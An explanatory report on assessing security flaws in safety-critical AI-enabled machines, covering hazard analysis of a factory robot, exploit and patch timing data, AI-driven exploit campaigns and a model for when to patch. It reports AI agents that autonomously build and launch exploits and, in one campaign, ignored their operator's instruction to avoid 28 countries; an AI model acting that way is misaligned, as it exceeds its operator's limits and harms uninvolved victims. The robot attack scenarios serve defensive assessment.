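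The scale also covers harms other than injury. Financial losses likely to bankrupt several people are rated "marginal", the same level as a major injury. The most severe type of harm determines the level, so an assessor concerned with injury should record which type it was.

### Starting from the hazard

These ratings all start from the flaw. A hazard analysis starts from the machine, and the engineer looks for whatever could make a signal go missing or arrive wrong. PAS 11281, a British code of practice from 2018 for connected vehicles, combines the two in a seven-step risk assessment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, set out the steps:

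1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the people with a stake in it, and agree which decisions the assessment has to support.
2. Collect the existing safety analyses, choose which attackers to consider and set the criteria for judging risk.
3. Find conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, and resolve them.
4. Go through the architecture, linking possible hazards to vulnerabilities, other causes and existing barriers.
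5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capabilities an attacker would need and the harm that could follow.
7. Review the barriers, test how much the result depends on uncertain assumptions, and add controls where necessary.

A team that has completed these steps once does not need to start again for every advisory. When a flaw affects a known component, the team usually returns to step 4, unless the flaw involves an attacker or a system that the team had left out of scope.

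TIGARS, the project that produced these notes, applied step 4 to a Yamaha golf cart converted into a self-driving taxi for private land. The team used a security-informed version of HAZOP, the hazard and operability study used in chemical plants. In an ordinary HAZOP, engineers apply guidewords such as "no action" to each flow of data or material to find what could go wrong, why, and what would follow. The TIGARS team added malicious acts to the possible causes. They assumed a skilled attacker who knew the vehicle well, since anyone could buy one and practise on it.

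One entry in their hazard log concerns the camera sending no image. Either a hardware failure or tampering with the lens could cause this, and in either case the cart makes an emergency stop for no reason. A cross-check against the laser scanner and checks before each test already reduced the risk. The team recommended two more diagnostics, one to confirm that the camera feed is live and another to check image quality. Both would help against accidents as well as attacks.

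The study found that an attacker who could alter the inputs or outputs of the cart's machine-learning components would be a credible threat. The conventional components were vulnerable too. An attacker could send false data to the planner that sets the target speed, causing the cart to crash into an obstacle that its laser scanner had already detected. They could also trigger the emergency brake at a bad moment, such as in the middle of a junction.

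The project's laboratory tests revealed problems that the hazard log alone doesn't show. A single brake instruction brought the cart to a complete stop, and errors in the measured distance sometimes triggered one when the obstacle was far enough away that braking was unnecessary. An attacker might therefore need only one false message to stop the cart. The laser scanner, partly meant to cover the camera's blind spot, sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. An assessor who lists the laser scanner as a remaining barrier therefore needs evidence that it works without the camera's help.

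TIGARS studied a research vehicle that was not built to automotive standards, so the weaknesses it found may not be typical of cars on sale. Bloomfield and colleagues expect industry to find PAS 11281 challenging. They advise reviewing the hazard analysis whenever new vulnerability information arrives, which is easier if the analysis already names the software behind each signal.

### Finding the claims that fail

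A hazard analysis can show that a flaw leads to injury without showing which parts of the safety case need correcting. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University look for these parts by working down an existing safety case one level at a time. They mark every claim, assumption and piece of evidence that might fail if someone acted maliciously, then examine the marked branches in more detail.

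Their example is a fast-food coffee cup, which contains no software. One assumption in its safety case is that nobody has built toxic material into the cup. This is reasonable if only accidents matter, but not if someone might want to poison customers. Lower in the safety case, the argument that the cups are safe in storage relies on protection from moisture, pressure and toxic substances, on printed instructions, and on a weekly check. All of these depend on people doing the right thing. The researchers therefore added claims that access to the store is restricted, that packages are protected from tampering, and that the people with access have been vetted.

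They rewrote the branch so that each claim covers both accidents and malice, because people writing the safety case would be less likely to notice where security and safety measures interfere if these security claims stayed in a separate block. In the new version, at least two people carry out the weekly check and record it in a form that nobody can alter.

The same group had earlier written a combined safety and security case for vehicle software updates, which helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for secure updates. This is some evidence that working through an argument can reveal real flaws. The coffee-cup method is an early exploration, and the group says it is not a full security analysis. It also depends on assumptions being written down. For example, reviewers can't mark the assumption that only the tested model can send results to the robot's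 planner if nobody recorded it.

### The FDA's yes-or-no test

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, published guidance in 2016 for deciding whether the remaining risk from a flaw in a device already in use is acceptable. (The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers what manufacturers should submit before a device goes on sale.) The manufacturer rates how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly this could hurt a patient, from temporary discomfort to death. It then classifies the risk, taking existing protections into account, as either "controlled" (acceptably low) or "uncontrolled". The FDA admits that some cases will be unclear but still wants the manufacturer to choose one of the two categories.

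Similar flaws can pose either controlled or uncontrolled risks. In one of the FDA's examples, a device has an open, unused communication port, but its design prevents anyone from installing unauthorised firmware remotely. An attacker would need physical access to the device, so the risk is controlled. In another, an attacker can install firmware through the open port and compromise the device's safety. That risk is uncontrolled, even though there are no known injuries.

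Loss of privacy does not count as patient harm in this test. The FDA treats a database flaw in a laboratory analyser as controlled because an outsider could read patients' information but not change it. The risk also depends on what the device does. A flaw that affects a thermometer's reading may carry a different risk from one that affects an insulin pump's dose.

A compensating control can change the assessed risk. In one example, a manufacturer with no patch ready tells hospitals to disconnect a device from their networks, and reassesses the risk as controlled. But the device can't stay disconnected permanently, so the manufacturer still has to supply a fix. The FDA's guidance sets time limits that depend on the outcome of the assessment.

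### Tracing a flaw through the factory robot

The parts-carrying robot uses a camera and a separate laser scanner to avoid people. Suppose the inference server's supplier discloses a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the server over the network run code on it.

The robot's SBOM lists the affected version, and the vulnerable interface is enabled because the fleet server uses it to check that the model is running. The factory's firewall blocks access from the internet, but thirty office computers and a contractor's laptop inside the network can reach the interface. An attacker would have to take over one of those first, which makes an attack harder but not implausible.

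The inference server sends the motion planner a list of the objects in view. An attacker running code on the server could remove every person from that list, or keep resending results from when the path was clear. The vehicle would then keep driving. Comparing the model's cryptographic hash with that of the tested version would not detect the attack, because the attacker does not need to change the model. The camera and the model could both be working correctly while the planner received false results.

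The scanner doesn't use the camera, so it would still stop the robot for someone standing on the floor. But nothing would protect the worker leaning out from the platform, who could suffer a major injury, or die if the robot is heavy and moving fast.

The assessor also has to check whether the edge computer can alter the scanner's settings. A mobile robot's scanner may have several protective fields, such as a long one for travelling and a short one for docking. In a good design, a separate safety controller selects the field based on the measured wheel speed, and changing the settings requires physical access, so an attacker on the edge computer can't weaken the scanner.

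But suppose the edge computer selects the field. The attacker could choose the docking field while the robot is travelling at full speed. If the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres

If the docking field reaches only 0.4 metres ahead, the robot would hit someone's legs before its brakes took effect. A single flaw in the inference server would have defeated both barriers.

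In the design with a separate safety controller, the safety case can no longer support the claim that the camera prevents collisions with people and loads above the scanning plane, because that claim assumes the planner receives the model's real output. The claim that the scanner protects people on the floor is still supported, so the robot might still be acceptable in areas without platforms or cranes. If the edge computer selects the scanner's field, neither claim is supported, and the owner has no sound argument for running the robot near people.

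### Passing findings between safety and security staff

Security staff would know which computers can reach the inference server, but probably not that people work on a platform beside the robot's route. Safety staff would know about the platform but might never hear of the advisory. The Safety Critical Systems Club's Security Informed Safety Working Group, a British group of specialists, released guidance on this problem in March 2025. The guidance gives a framework for a "co-assurance case", an argument that covers safety and security together throughout a system's life. It applies Johnson and Kelly's framework of separate but coordinated analyses and extends the principles in a code of practice from the IET, a professional body for engineers.

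According to Vankeirsbilck's *Co assuring Security and Safety during software Development*, under the IET code the safety and security teams' assessments should inform each other. Staff should identify where safety and security interact and state how confident they are in their results. One sign of good practice is using HAZOP results in the security analysis.

For the robot, the security staff could start by sending a short note that identifies the component, what an attacker could control, what the attacker would need first, and how sure the staff are of each point. The safety staff would reply with the hazard, the claims affected and the barriers they are still counting on. They would also ask who can change the scanner's settings, because the scanner counts as a barrier only if the attacker can't alter it. That question would require at least one more round. If the case closes because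 a firewall rule blocks the attack, whoever maintains the firewall needs to know that the decision depends on that rule.

Each team may assume that the other is responsible for an issue. For example, security staff could regard the password for the scanner's settings as part of the safety equipment, while safety staff regard it as an IT matter. British government guidance, *Managing tensions between security safety and human factors* (2025), recommends that teams escalate requirements outside their scope, which would at least make someone responsible for the password.

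The evidence for co-assurance is thin. Johnson evaluated the framework only partially, through case studies, and found that it had "some utility" in modelling the relationships between the two fields and identifying gaps. In summer 2025 the club's working group was still writing guidance on how to evaluate risks that emerge while a system is in operation, such as those from a newly disclosed vulnerability. The 2025 guidance can help a factory decide who talks to whom, but the two teams still have to judge the risk themselves.

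### Judgement, likelihood and combinations

All of these methods depend on judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that many decisions in a security-informed analysis rely on experts, and call for more training. Two competent teams could disagree about whether a contractor's laptop is a realistic way for an attacker to get in. Bandur and his co-authors suggest having an independent team look for hazards the first team missed, and recording the attempt in the safety case. An owner with little time could limit this check to findings of "no effect on safety", where a mistake might otherwise go unnoticed for years.

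Likelihood is harder to check. The FDA says that estimating the probability of an attack is often very difficult. When there are no data, it accepts a reasonable worst-case estimate or a probability of one, though it prefers that manufacturers use a rating tool such as CVSS. Setting the probability to one avoids false precision but makes every flaw with serious consequences look equally urgent. A CVSS score helps to separate these flaws by how easy they are to attack, but it doesn't measure whether anyone wants to attack them. For a rare machine, step 6 of PAS 11281 is probably more useful than an invented probability, because a team can often establish what access and skills an attacker would need.

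CVSS and EPSS rate flaws one at a time, so neither deals well with flaws that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose an earlier review of the robot found the password for the scanner's settings in a readable file on the edge computer, and the reviewers closed the finding because no outsider could run code there. The flaw in the inference server now makes that possible, and an attacker could use the password to weaken the scanner. This could happen even in the design with a separate safety controller, if the scanner accepts changes over the network. The new advisory won't mention the password file. The FDA advises manufacturers to assess the future impact of flaws that pose no apparent risk today. This is practical only if reviewers record why they closed each finding. The assessor can then list everything an attacker could reach from the newly vulnerable component and reopen each finding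 that was closed because it was out of reach.

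## How fast are vulnerabilities exploited and fixed?

An owner who finds that a flaw matters for safety needs to know how long they have to act. Time to exploit runs from the disclosure of a flaw to the first known attack that uses it. Time to fix runs from disclosure until the owner installs the patch. If attackers need 10 days and the owner needs 43, the machine is exposed for 33 days to an attack already in use.

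According to the best recent figures, organisations typically take more than a month to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to use. Attackers never use most flaws, but when they do use one, they have often started by the day the flaw becomes public.

### Time to exploit

VulnCheck found 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of an attack first appeared in the first half of 2026. According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), that is 1.4% of the number of CVEs published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The company's summary, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), reports that attackers used 23.43% of the 495 on or before the day the CVE was published, compared with 28.93% in 2025, and that the median time from CVE publication to evidence of attack was 80 days, down from 120.

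About 116 vulnerabilities were attacked by their first day in half a year. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* mistakenly applies the 23.43% to all vulnerabilities, which would put the number at roughly 8,000.

The fall in the median is also less alarming than it looks. VulnCheck found that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days held steady at roughly 200, even as the number of CVEs rose sharply. If so, most of the change comes from flaws that attackers first exploited after 31 days, and the fastest attackers were about as fast as before.

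Mandiant, Google's incident response company, instead counts from the patch's release. The mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026* (2026). A negative number means that attacks came before the patch on average. Flaws that attackers use before a patch exists are called zero-days, and a few that were exploited long before their patches can lower the mean considerably. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws 5, 10, 10 and 20 days after their patches, and a fifth 80 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days but the median is 10 days after the patch. An owner who patched within four days would have been in time for four of the five.

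Prompt patching helps even for a zero-day. Mandiant tracked at least four groups that probably used a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before SAP fixed it in April 2025. Six more groups began using it after the patch came out.

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports a median of 5 days from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's KEV catalogue, down from 8.5. VulnCheck's figure of 80 days covers a much larger list, which probably includes more old flaws that attackers first exploited long after publication. Neither figure measures the time to the first attack, because a flaw can be listed only after someone notices and reports an attack. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, explains that VulnCheck uses the CVE's publication date to approximate when defenders learn of a flaw. If the CVE is published weeks after the manufacturer's advisory,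 an attack between the two dates can look like a zero-day even though defenders could already have known about the flaw.

Like EPSS scores, these lists depend on where people were monitoring for attacks. They are good evidence that attackers can exploit vulnerabilities quickly, but they can't show that robots aren't being attacked.

Google's analysts found that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026). Zero-day exploits reached 22 in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. VulnCheck's later count of 1,363 for the year so far also suggests a much busier second half, if the company counted those flaws the same way as the 495 from the first half.

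### Time to fix

The most widely quoted figures on repair come from Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*. According to CyberScoop, the report found that more than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws affecting them, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43. Results for ordinary flaws are unlikely to be better, since KEV flaws are already under attack.

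The 43-day median apparently covers individual matches found by a scanner (Verizon's phrase is "fully patched by detection"), while the 26% covers flaws removed everywhere in an organisation. The two figures must measure different things, because if organisations never finished fixing three quarters of the flaws, the median fix time across all of them could not be 43 days. Both figures would omit equipment that nobody scans, which includes many industrial controllers.

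Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says that the security company Qualys supplied more than a billion anonymised repair records for this research. Qualys sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it benefits if readers conclude that they are falling behind. The records come from organisations that already use such tools, so the figures probably overstate how well organisations in general fix vulnerabilities.

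AI did not cause this slowdown. Organisations were already getting slower when the number of new CVEs began to rise sharply. The data run from November 2024 to October 2025 (Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026), before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest | Previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
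| VulnCheck | CVE published | VulnCheck has evidence of attack | Median 80 days | 120 days |
| Rapid7 | Flaw published | CISA adds it to KEV | Median 5 days | 8.5 days |
| Mandiant | Patch released | Attackers use the flaw | Mean −7 days (estimate) | −1 day |
| Verizon, quoted by CyberScoop | Apparently, scanner finds the flaw | Owner has fully patched it | Median 43 days | 32 days |

About 200 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws (roughly 40%) were exploited within 31 days, before Verizon's median repair time of 43 days. Comparing only VulnCheck's 80 days with Verizon's 43 could therefore give the misleading impression that most owners patch in time.

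Repair time also depends heavily on the type of machine. Cybernews reports that Microsoft's own median is about two weeks for Windows workstations, more than a month for Windows servers, and sometimes over ten weeks for Linux servers. Network appliances can go unpatched for more than a year. Inference servers and robots' onboard computers commonly run Linux, so owners who plan on the 43-day median may be too optimistic.

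### How AI turns a patch into an exploit

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the automated search found 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700 of them, and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Each exploit cost about $1,279, while the hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one.

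An attacker needs a foothold on the machine before using such an exploit. On the factory robot, the flaw in the inference server would provide one, and a kernel exploit could then give access to everything else on the edge computer. OpenAI is reporting the bugs and submitting patches, which should eventually make Linux safer, but owners will have to install them.

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. With open-source software, anyone can compare the code before and after the patch, work out what the changed lines prevent, write an input that triggers the old behaviour, and try it on an unpatched copy. With a closed product, attackers first have to reconstruct readable code from the compiled program. Specialists have done this by hand for decades. An AI agent can follow the same steps, read the error messages when an attempt fails, and keep trying.

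In an exercise on Drupal, a system for running websites, AI with human help got from the patch to a working exploit in 51 minutes. A case involving React, a library for building web pages, took 30 minutes. These cases show that an exploit can be built that quickly for two particular flaws, but they don't establish a typical time, because people seldom publish their failed attempts. Drupal and React are also easier targets than most, because their code is public and anyone can set up a test copy in minutes. Still, owners of exposed web software can no longer count on having a week to install a patch before someone can exploit the flaw.

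Google has since found an attacker doing this. Help Net Security describes an exposed server on which the attacker ran a framework called exploit_agent. It compares popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw, then writes an exploit and launches it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws without human involvement. Based on the victims' data, the attacker seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

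*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a larger campaign, using figures from the security company GreyNoise. At the end of August 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws in the print-management server PaperCut that had become public four days earlier. The agents built a test laboratory, wrote exploits and broke into their first victim in under four hours. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. The article comes from the investment firm a16z, which has an interest in the market for AI security, but the campaign hit real victims. The agents also ignored their operator's instruction to avoid 28 countries, so a hospital or plant could be compromised even if the attacker meant to leave it alone.

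Many AI-written exploits don't work. After the PHP project patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and defenders had to check each one. CVSS and SSVC both rely on whether a public exploit is available, and fakes make that signal less reliable because an assessor may mistake one for a working exploit.

So far, attackers have exploited flaws found by AI about as often as other flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% for vulnerabilities overall. Many of these flaws are recent, so attackers have had little time to use them. The count also leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit flaws that people found.

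### What attackers do with AI agents

Much of the recent alarm is about ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 for testing a network's defences. Its operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. The developer withdrew it in October after criminals and state groups began using it, but copies still circulate. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists healthcare, energy and manufacturing among the sectors attacked with it.

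Official bodies broadly agree about how such tools change attacks. On 30 November CISA published an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, after responding to numerous incidents in government and critical infrastructure. It did not give the number of incidents. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the alert's main finding, that the tools let attackers work faster and against more targets but do not change their tactics or the vulnerabilities they exploit.

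Six days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had gone further in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the agency found attackers mainly using default or leaked passwords, weak programming interfaces and badly configured systems, rather than software vulnerabilities, old or new. Time to exploit and time to fix don't cover such attacks, because there is no patch to wait for when, for example, a robot's controller still has its factory password.

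Microsoft watched a Chinese state-aligned group go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In another case, an agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a company's secrets store in five minutes. An operator who reviews security alerts each morning would have learned of either attack after it had succeeded.

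According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the security company CrowdStrike found that another Chinese group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got in and carried on working at only nine of them, though there may have been other break-ins it couldn't see. A person directed the campaign throughout.

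The agents are also noisy. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) draws on incidents since late August, and Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) summarises the details. One agent tested 27 cloud permissions in 23 seconds, and another generated 240 log entries by repeatedly failing to plant a malicious file. Google judged this use of AI early, unsophisticated and noisy, but successful. Defenders benefit from the noise only if they keep logs and read them. Both Google and the NCSC expect later tools to be stealthier.

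In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, without help or a deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes an NCSC official cautioning that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, though he also noted that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The tests suggest that the warnings about familiar tactics, which describe what attackers did in autumn 2026 with mostly cheap models, may not hold for long.

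### Why physical systems are different

Attacking industrial equipment is harder to automate. Forescout, a company that secures such equipment, experimented with using AI to move an exploit from one industrial controller to another. This took expert input and more than $500 of model use, and an attempt to extend the exploit disabled the device.

The price is no obstacle, as it is less than half what OpenAI paid per Linux exploit. Expertise and hardware matter more. Software agents can restore a crashed test copy of a website in seconds and try again thousands of times, but somebody has to repair or replace a broken controller. Different controllers may also use different processors and memory layouts, so an exploit for one rarely works unchanged on another. This single experiment is no better a guide to the typical case than the Drupal exercise, and better models will probably need less help.

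An attack that disables a controller can endanger people nearby even when the attacker, such as a thief who wanted to stay hidden, has failed. The danger depends on the machine. A conveyor that loses its controller may coast to a stop, while a chemical reactor that loses its cooling control may overheat unless a separate safety system steps in. Unskilled attackers with AI tools could cause such failures without intending to.

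Rik Ferguson of Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that the wrong defensive action can disrupt industrial and medical systems as much as an attack. For example, the automatic patching that keeps office computers up to date could restart a ventilator while it is in use.

Repairs therefore involve more people. A factory may have to wait for a planned shutdown, because restarting one controller can halt a whole production line. An executive at the security company Bridewell told ITPro that older control systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls. A hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to release a tested update, then find every affected pump and take it out of use while the update is installed. A car manufacturer has to prepare updates for many combinations of model, year and equipment, and some vehicles can only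 be updated in a workshop.

A Linux flaw from October 2026 shows how delays add up before owners can begin patching their systems. The flaw was in the code that accepts network connections, and the fix changed four lines. The kernel's developers released the fix in mid-October, but on 31 October Hackaday found that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major distributors of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Anthropic had already used its Claude model to write a working exploit, and a security researcher had seen scans that seemed intended to find vulnerable servers.

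Suppose the factory robot runs one of those versions. If the distributor takes three weeks, the robot's manufacturer takes six to build and test its own update, and the factory's next planned stop is four weeks after that, the robot receives the fix after 13 weeks. The factory's staff control only the last four weeks, so even if they installed the update on the day it arrived, the robot would have been vulnerable for nine.

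Patrick Miller, writing for Ampyx Cyber, argues that owners of control systems cannot beat attackers by patching faster and should focus on whether outsiders can reach their machines. He cites a count of 134,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet, and says the year's incidents had more to do with reachable devices than with unpatched ones. Miller's firm advises industrial companies on security, but his argument is consistent with the NCSC's findings. It applies less well to a machine that must stay connected, such as a robot that takes its tasks from a fleet server.

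None of the figures from VulnCheck, Mandiant, Rapid7 or Verizon separates out machines in which AI affects safety. Mandiant ranks healthcare fourth among the sectors it investigates, but it classifies whole organisations, so a breach of a hospital's billing computers counts the same as a breach of its pumps. Microsoft's figure for network appliances may be the nearest comparison for a robot, since owners of both depend on one manufacturer for updates and are reluctant to switch the equipment off, and it suggests planning for fixes to take months.

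An owner can get a better estimate by recording the dates when each flaw's advisory came out, when the manufacturer supplied an update for the owner's machines, and when staff finished installing it across the fleet. After a dozen flaws, these dates would show how much of the delay the owner could remove and how much would need a different contract with the manufacturer.

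## When should a safety-critical system be patched?

A bad patch can cause an accident on a machine that can injure people, whereas on an office computer it usually loses somebody an afternoon's work. The owner of a dangerous machine therefore has to weigh the risk of an attack while the flaw remains against the risk of installing a patch before anyone has checked what it does.

Suppose the supplier releases a fix for the flaw in the factory robot's inference server that lets an attacker hide people from the motion planner. Until the owner installs it, the worker leaning out from the platform is safe only as long as nobody attacks. But the new version may process images more slowly. If it takes an extra 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second will travel another 30 centimetres before it starts to brake, which might be enough to hit the worker.

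Patching early has other disadvantages. The robot is out of service during the installation, and for longer if the installation fails. The patch may also invalidate an approval, since an assessor approves a particular configuration and the patch changes it. Claroty, which sells security for industrial and medical equipment, says in its blog post *Does BOD 26-04 Go Far Enough for CPS Security* that many industrial manufacturers require control systems to run at certain patch levels. An owner who updates a library without the manufacturer's agreement may remove the vulnerability but lose the evidence that the machine is safe.

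### The four options

Once an assessor has traced a flaw to a hazard, the owner can stop the machine, patch it immediately, reduce the risk and patch at the next safe opportunity, or defer the patch and record the reason.

Stopping the system works well for a robot that can park and switch off its motors, but stopping a ventilator can harm the patient, and shutting down a chemical reactor quickly can be dangerous. Patching immediately makes most sense when attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the owner has no other way to keep them out.

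The factory could reduce the risk first and install the patch during the next planned stop. Until then, it could let only the fleet server connect to the robot, shutting out the office computers and the contractor's laptop. It could defer patching a flaw that can't affect a safety function, such as the one in the server that stores copies of maintenance records. The record should give the fact that justified the decision, the name of whoever made it and a date for reviewing it, because a deferral without a date can easily become permanent.

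### A simple model of the best delay

A small calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Let *r* be the chance per day of a successful attack on the unpatched machine, and *H* the harm it would do. Let *p* be the chance that the patch, on the day of its release, contains a fault that would hurt someone, and *F* the harm from that fault. Testing finds and removes such faults at a rate of *k* per day. If the owner waits *d* days, the expected loss is

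*rHd* + *pF* · exp(−*kd*)

The first part, the risk of attack, grows by the same amount every day. The second part, the risk from the patch, falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Another day's wait is worthwhile as long as testing removes more expected harm than the extra exposure adds. The two are equal when the delay is

*d* = ln(*kpF* ÷ *rH*) ÷ *k*

If this comes out negative, the owner should patch at once.

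For the robot, suppose *p* is 0.02, *k* is 0.5 and an attack would do as much harm as a patch fault. These values are invented. Testing then removes about 39% of the remaining patch risk each day. The table gives the expected loss as a fraction of *H*.

| Situation | *r* | Best delay | Loss at best delay | Loss if patched at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of attacks | 0.001 | 4.6 days | 0.0066 | 0.02 |
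| Attackers are using the flaw | 0.01 | None | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Owner has isolated the robot | 0.0001 | 9.2 days | 0.0011 | 0.02 |

Under the formula, patching at once is best when attackers are using the flaw, but this still leaves a one-in-fifty chance of a dangerous fault, which few safety engineers would accept. The formula only finds the best day to patch, and on some machines even that day is too dangerous. If the owner can isolate the robot, test the patch for nine days and then install it, the expected loss is about 18 times lower.

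The same formula applies to stopping the robot during testing, with the daily cost of standing idle in place of *rH*. Stopping is better than running whenever an idle day costs less than a day's expected harm from attack. This comparison assigns injury a monetary value, whereas a safety case usually sets a limit on risk. If running the robot would exceed that limit, the robot has to stop, however much the idle day costs.

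### Where such models come from

According to *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002), administrators who patch too soon risk suffering from bugs in the patch, while those who patch too late risk being hacked. *LWN*'s summary, *When should one apply security patches?*, places the best time where two curves cross, one of which is the cost of recovering from a failed update multiplied by the probability of that failure. The crossing point is a good approximation of the best time. For the robot with no sign of attacks, the curves cross at about 3.5 days, while the total loss is lowest at 4.6 days.

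The study also looked at how often patches go wrong. Adam Shostack, who co-wrote it, later said on a security mailing list that vendors eventually replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days. In *Microsoft and Security*, he added that the team would have been happy to tease vendors for shoddy patches, because administrators remember the bad ones and forget the rest. One in six is not a value for *p*, because a replaced patch isn't necessarily dangerous and the software was from 2002.

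His figures do suggest that an owner gains little by waiting for others to find the faults. If vendors made half the replacements within 30 days, *k* would be about 0.023, and the robot's owner should patch at once even with no sign of attacks. If they made 90% of them in that time, the best delay would be 5.6 days, but waiting that long would cut the expected loss only from 0.020 to 0.019. Waiting is worthwhile mainly for an owner or manufacturer who spends the time testing.

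Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built an economic model for large organisations, in which the arrival of a patch disturbs both confidentiality and availability. They note that practical use would require richer models that reflect how critical each component is. For a robot or a pump, such a model would also have to account for injuries.

### How much the guesses matter

The attack rate is the hardest input to estimate. EPSS might give a flaw a 3% chance of exploitation within 30 days, or about 0.001 per day, but that covers attacks on anybody. The chance for one robot could be much lower, or higher if someone wants to harm that factory. The risk of a dangerous patch fault is also rarely known, though a manufacturer could estimate it from its own past updates. How quickly testing finds faults depends on the laboratory. The two kinds of harm are easier to estimate because only their ratio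 affects the best delay.

With the other values unchanged, a tenfold error in the attack rate changes the best delay by 4.6 days, and doubling the chance of a patch fault adds 1.4 days. The robot's best delay falls from 4.6 days to zero if an attack would do ten times as much harm as a patch fault, and rises to 9.2 days if a patch fault would do ten times as much harm as an attack.

Slower testing doesn't always justify a longer wait before patching. Halving the testing rate from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the best delay to 6.4 days, but at a rate of 0.05 the best delay is zero, because the risk of attack then grows faster than testing can reduce the risk from the patch.

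The exact day matters little if the estimated attack rate is right. Waiting for a planned stop on day 7 gives an expected loss of 0.0076, compared with 0.0066 at the best moment. But if the attack rate is really 0.01, waiting those seven days raises the expected loss to about 0.07, more than three times the loss from patching at once. An owner who is unsure of the attack rate would do better to lower it by isolating the machine than to refine the date.

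A published exploit or an entry in the KEV catalogue can also raise the attack rate overnight. If the rate rises from 0.001 to 0.01 on the second day of testing, the owner should stop waiting. The chance of a dangerous patch fault is still about 0.7% at that point, which is also a reason to stop or isolate the robot.

### CISA's four questions

Few organisations can estimate these numbers, so regulators tend to set deadlines instead. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets compulsory deadlines for US civilian federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities. Its stated aim is to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer work on the others (CISA, 2026). The directive replaced two earlier ones, and agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply with its deadlines.

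The directive asks four questions:

- Can untrusted people reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to exploiting it?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), each agency answers the question about exposure, and CISA publishes answers to the other three. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for every combination of answers.

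| Publicly exposed | Attackers can automate it | Control gained | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
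| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which on an industrial machine could be years away.

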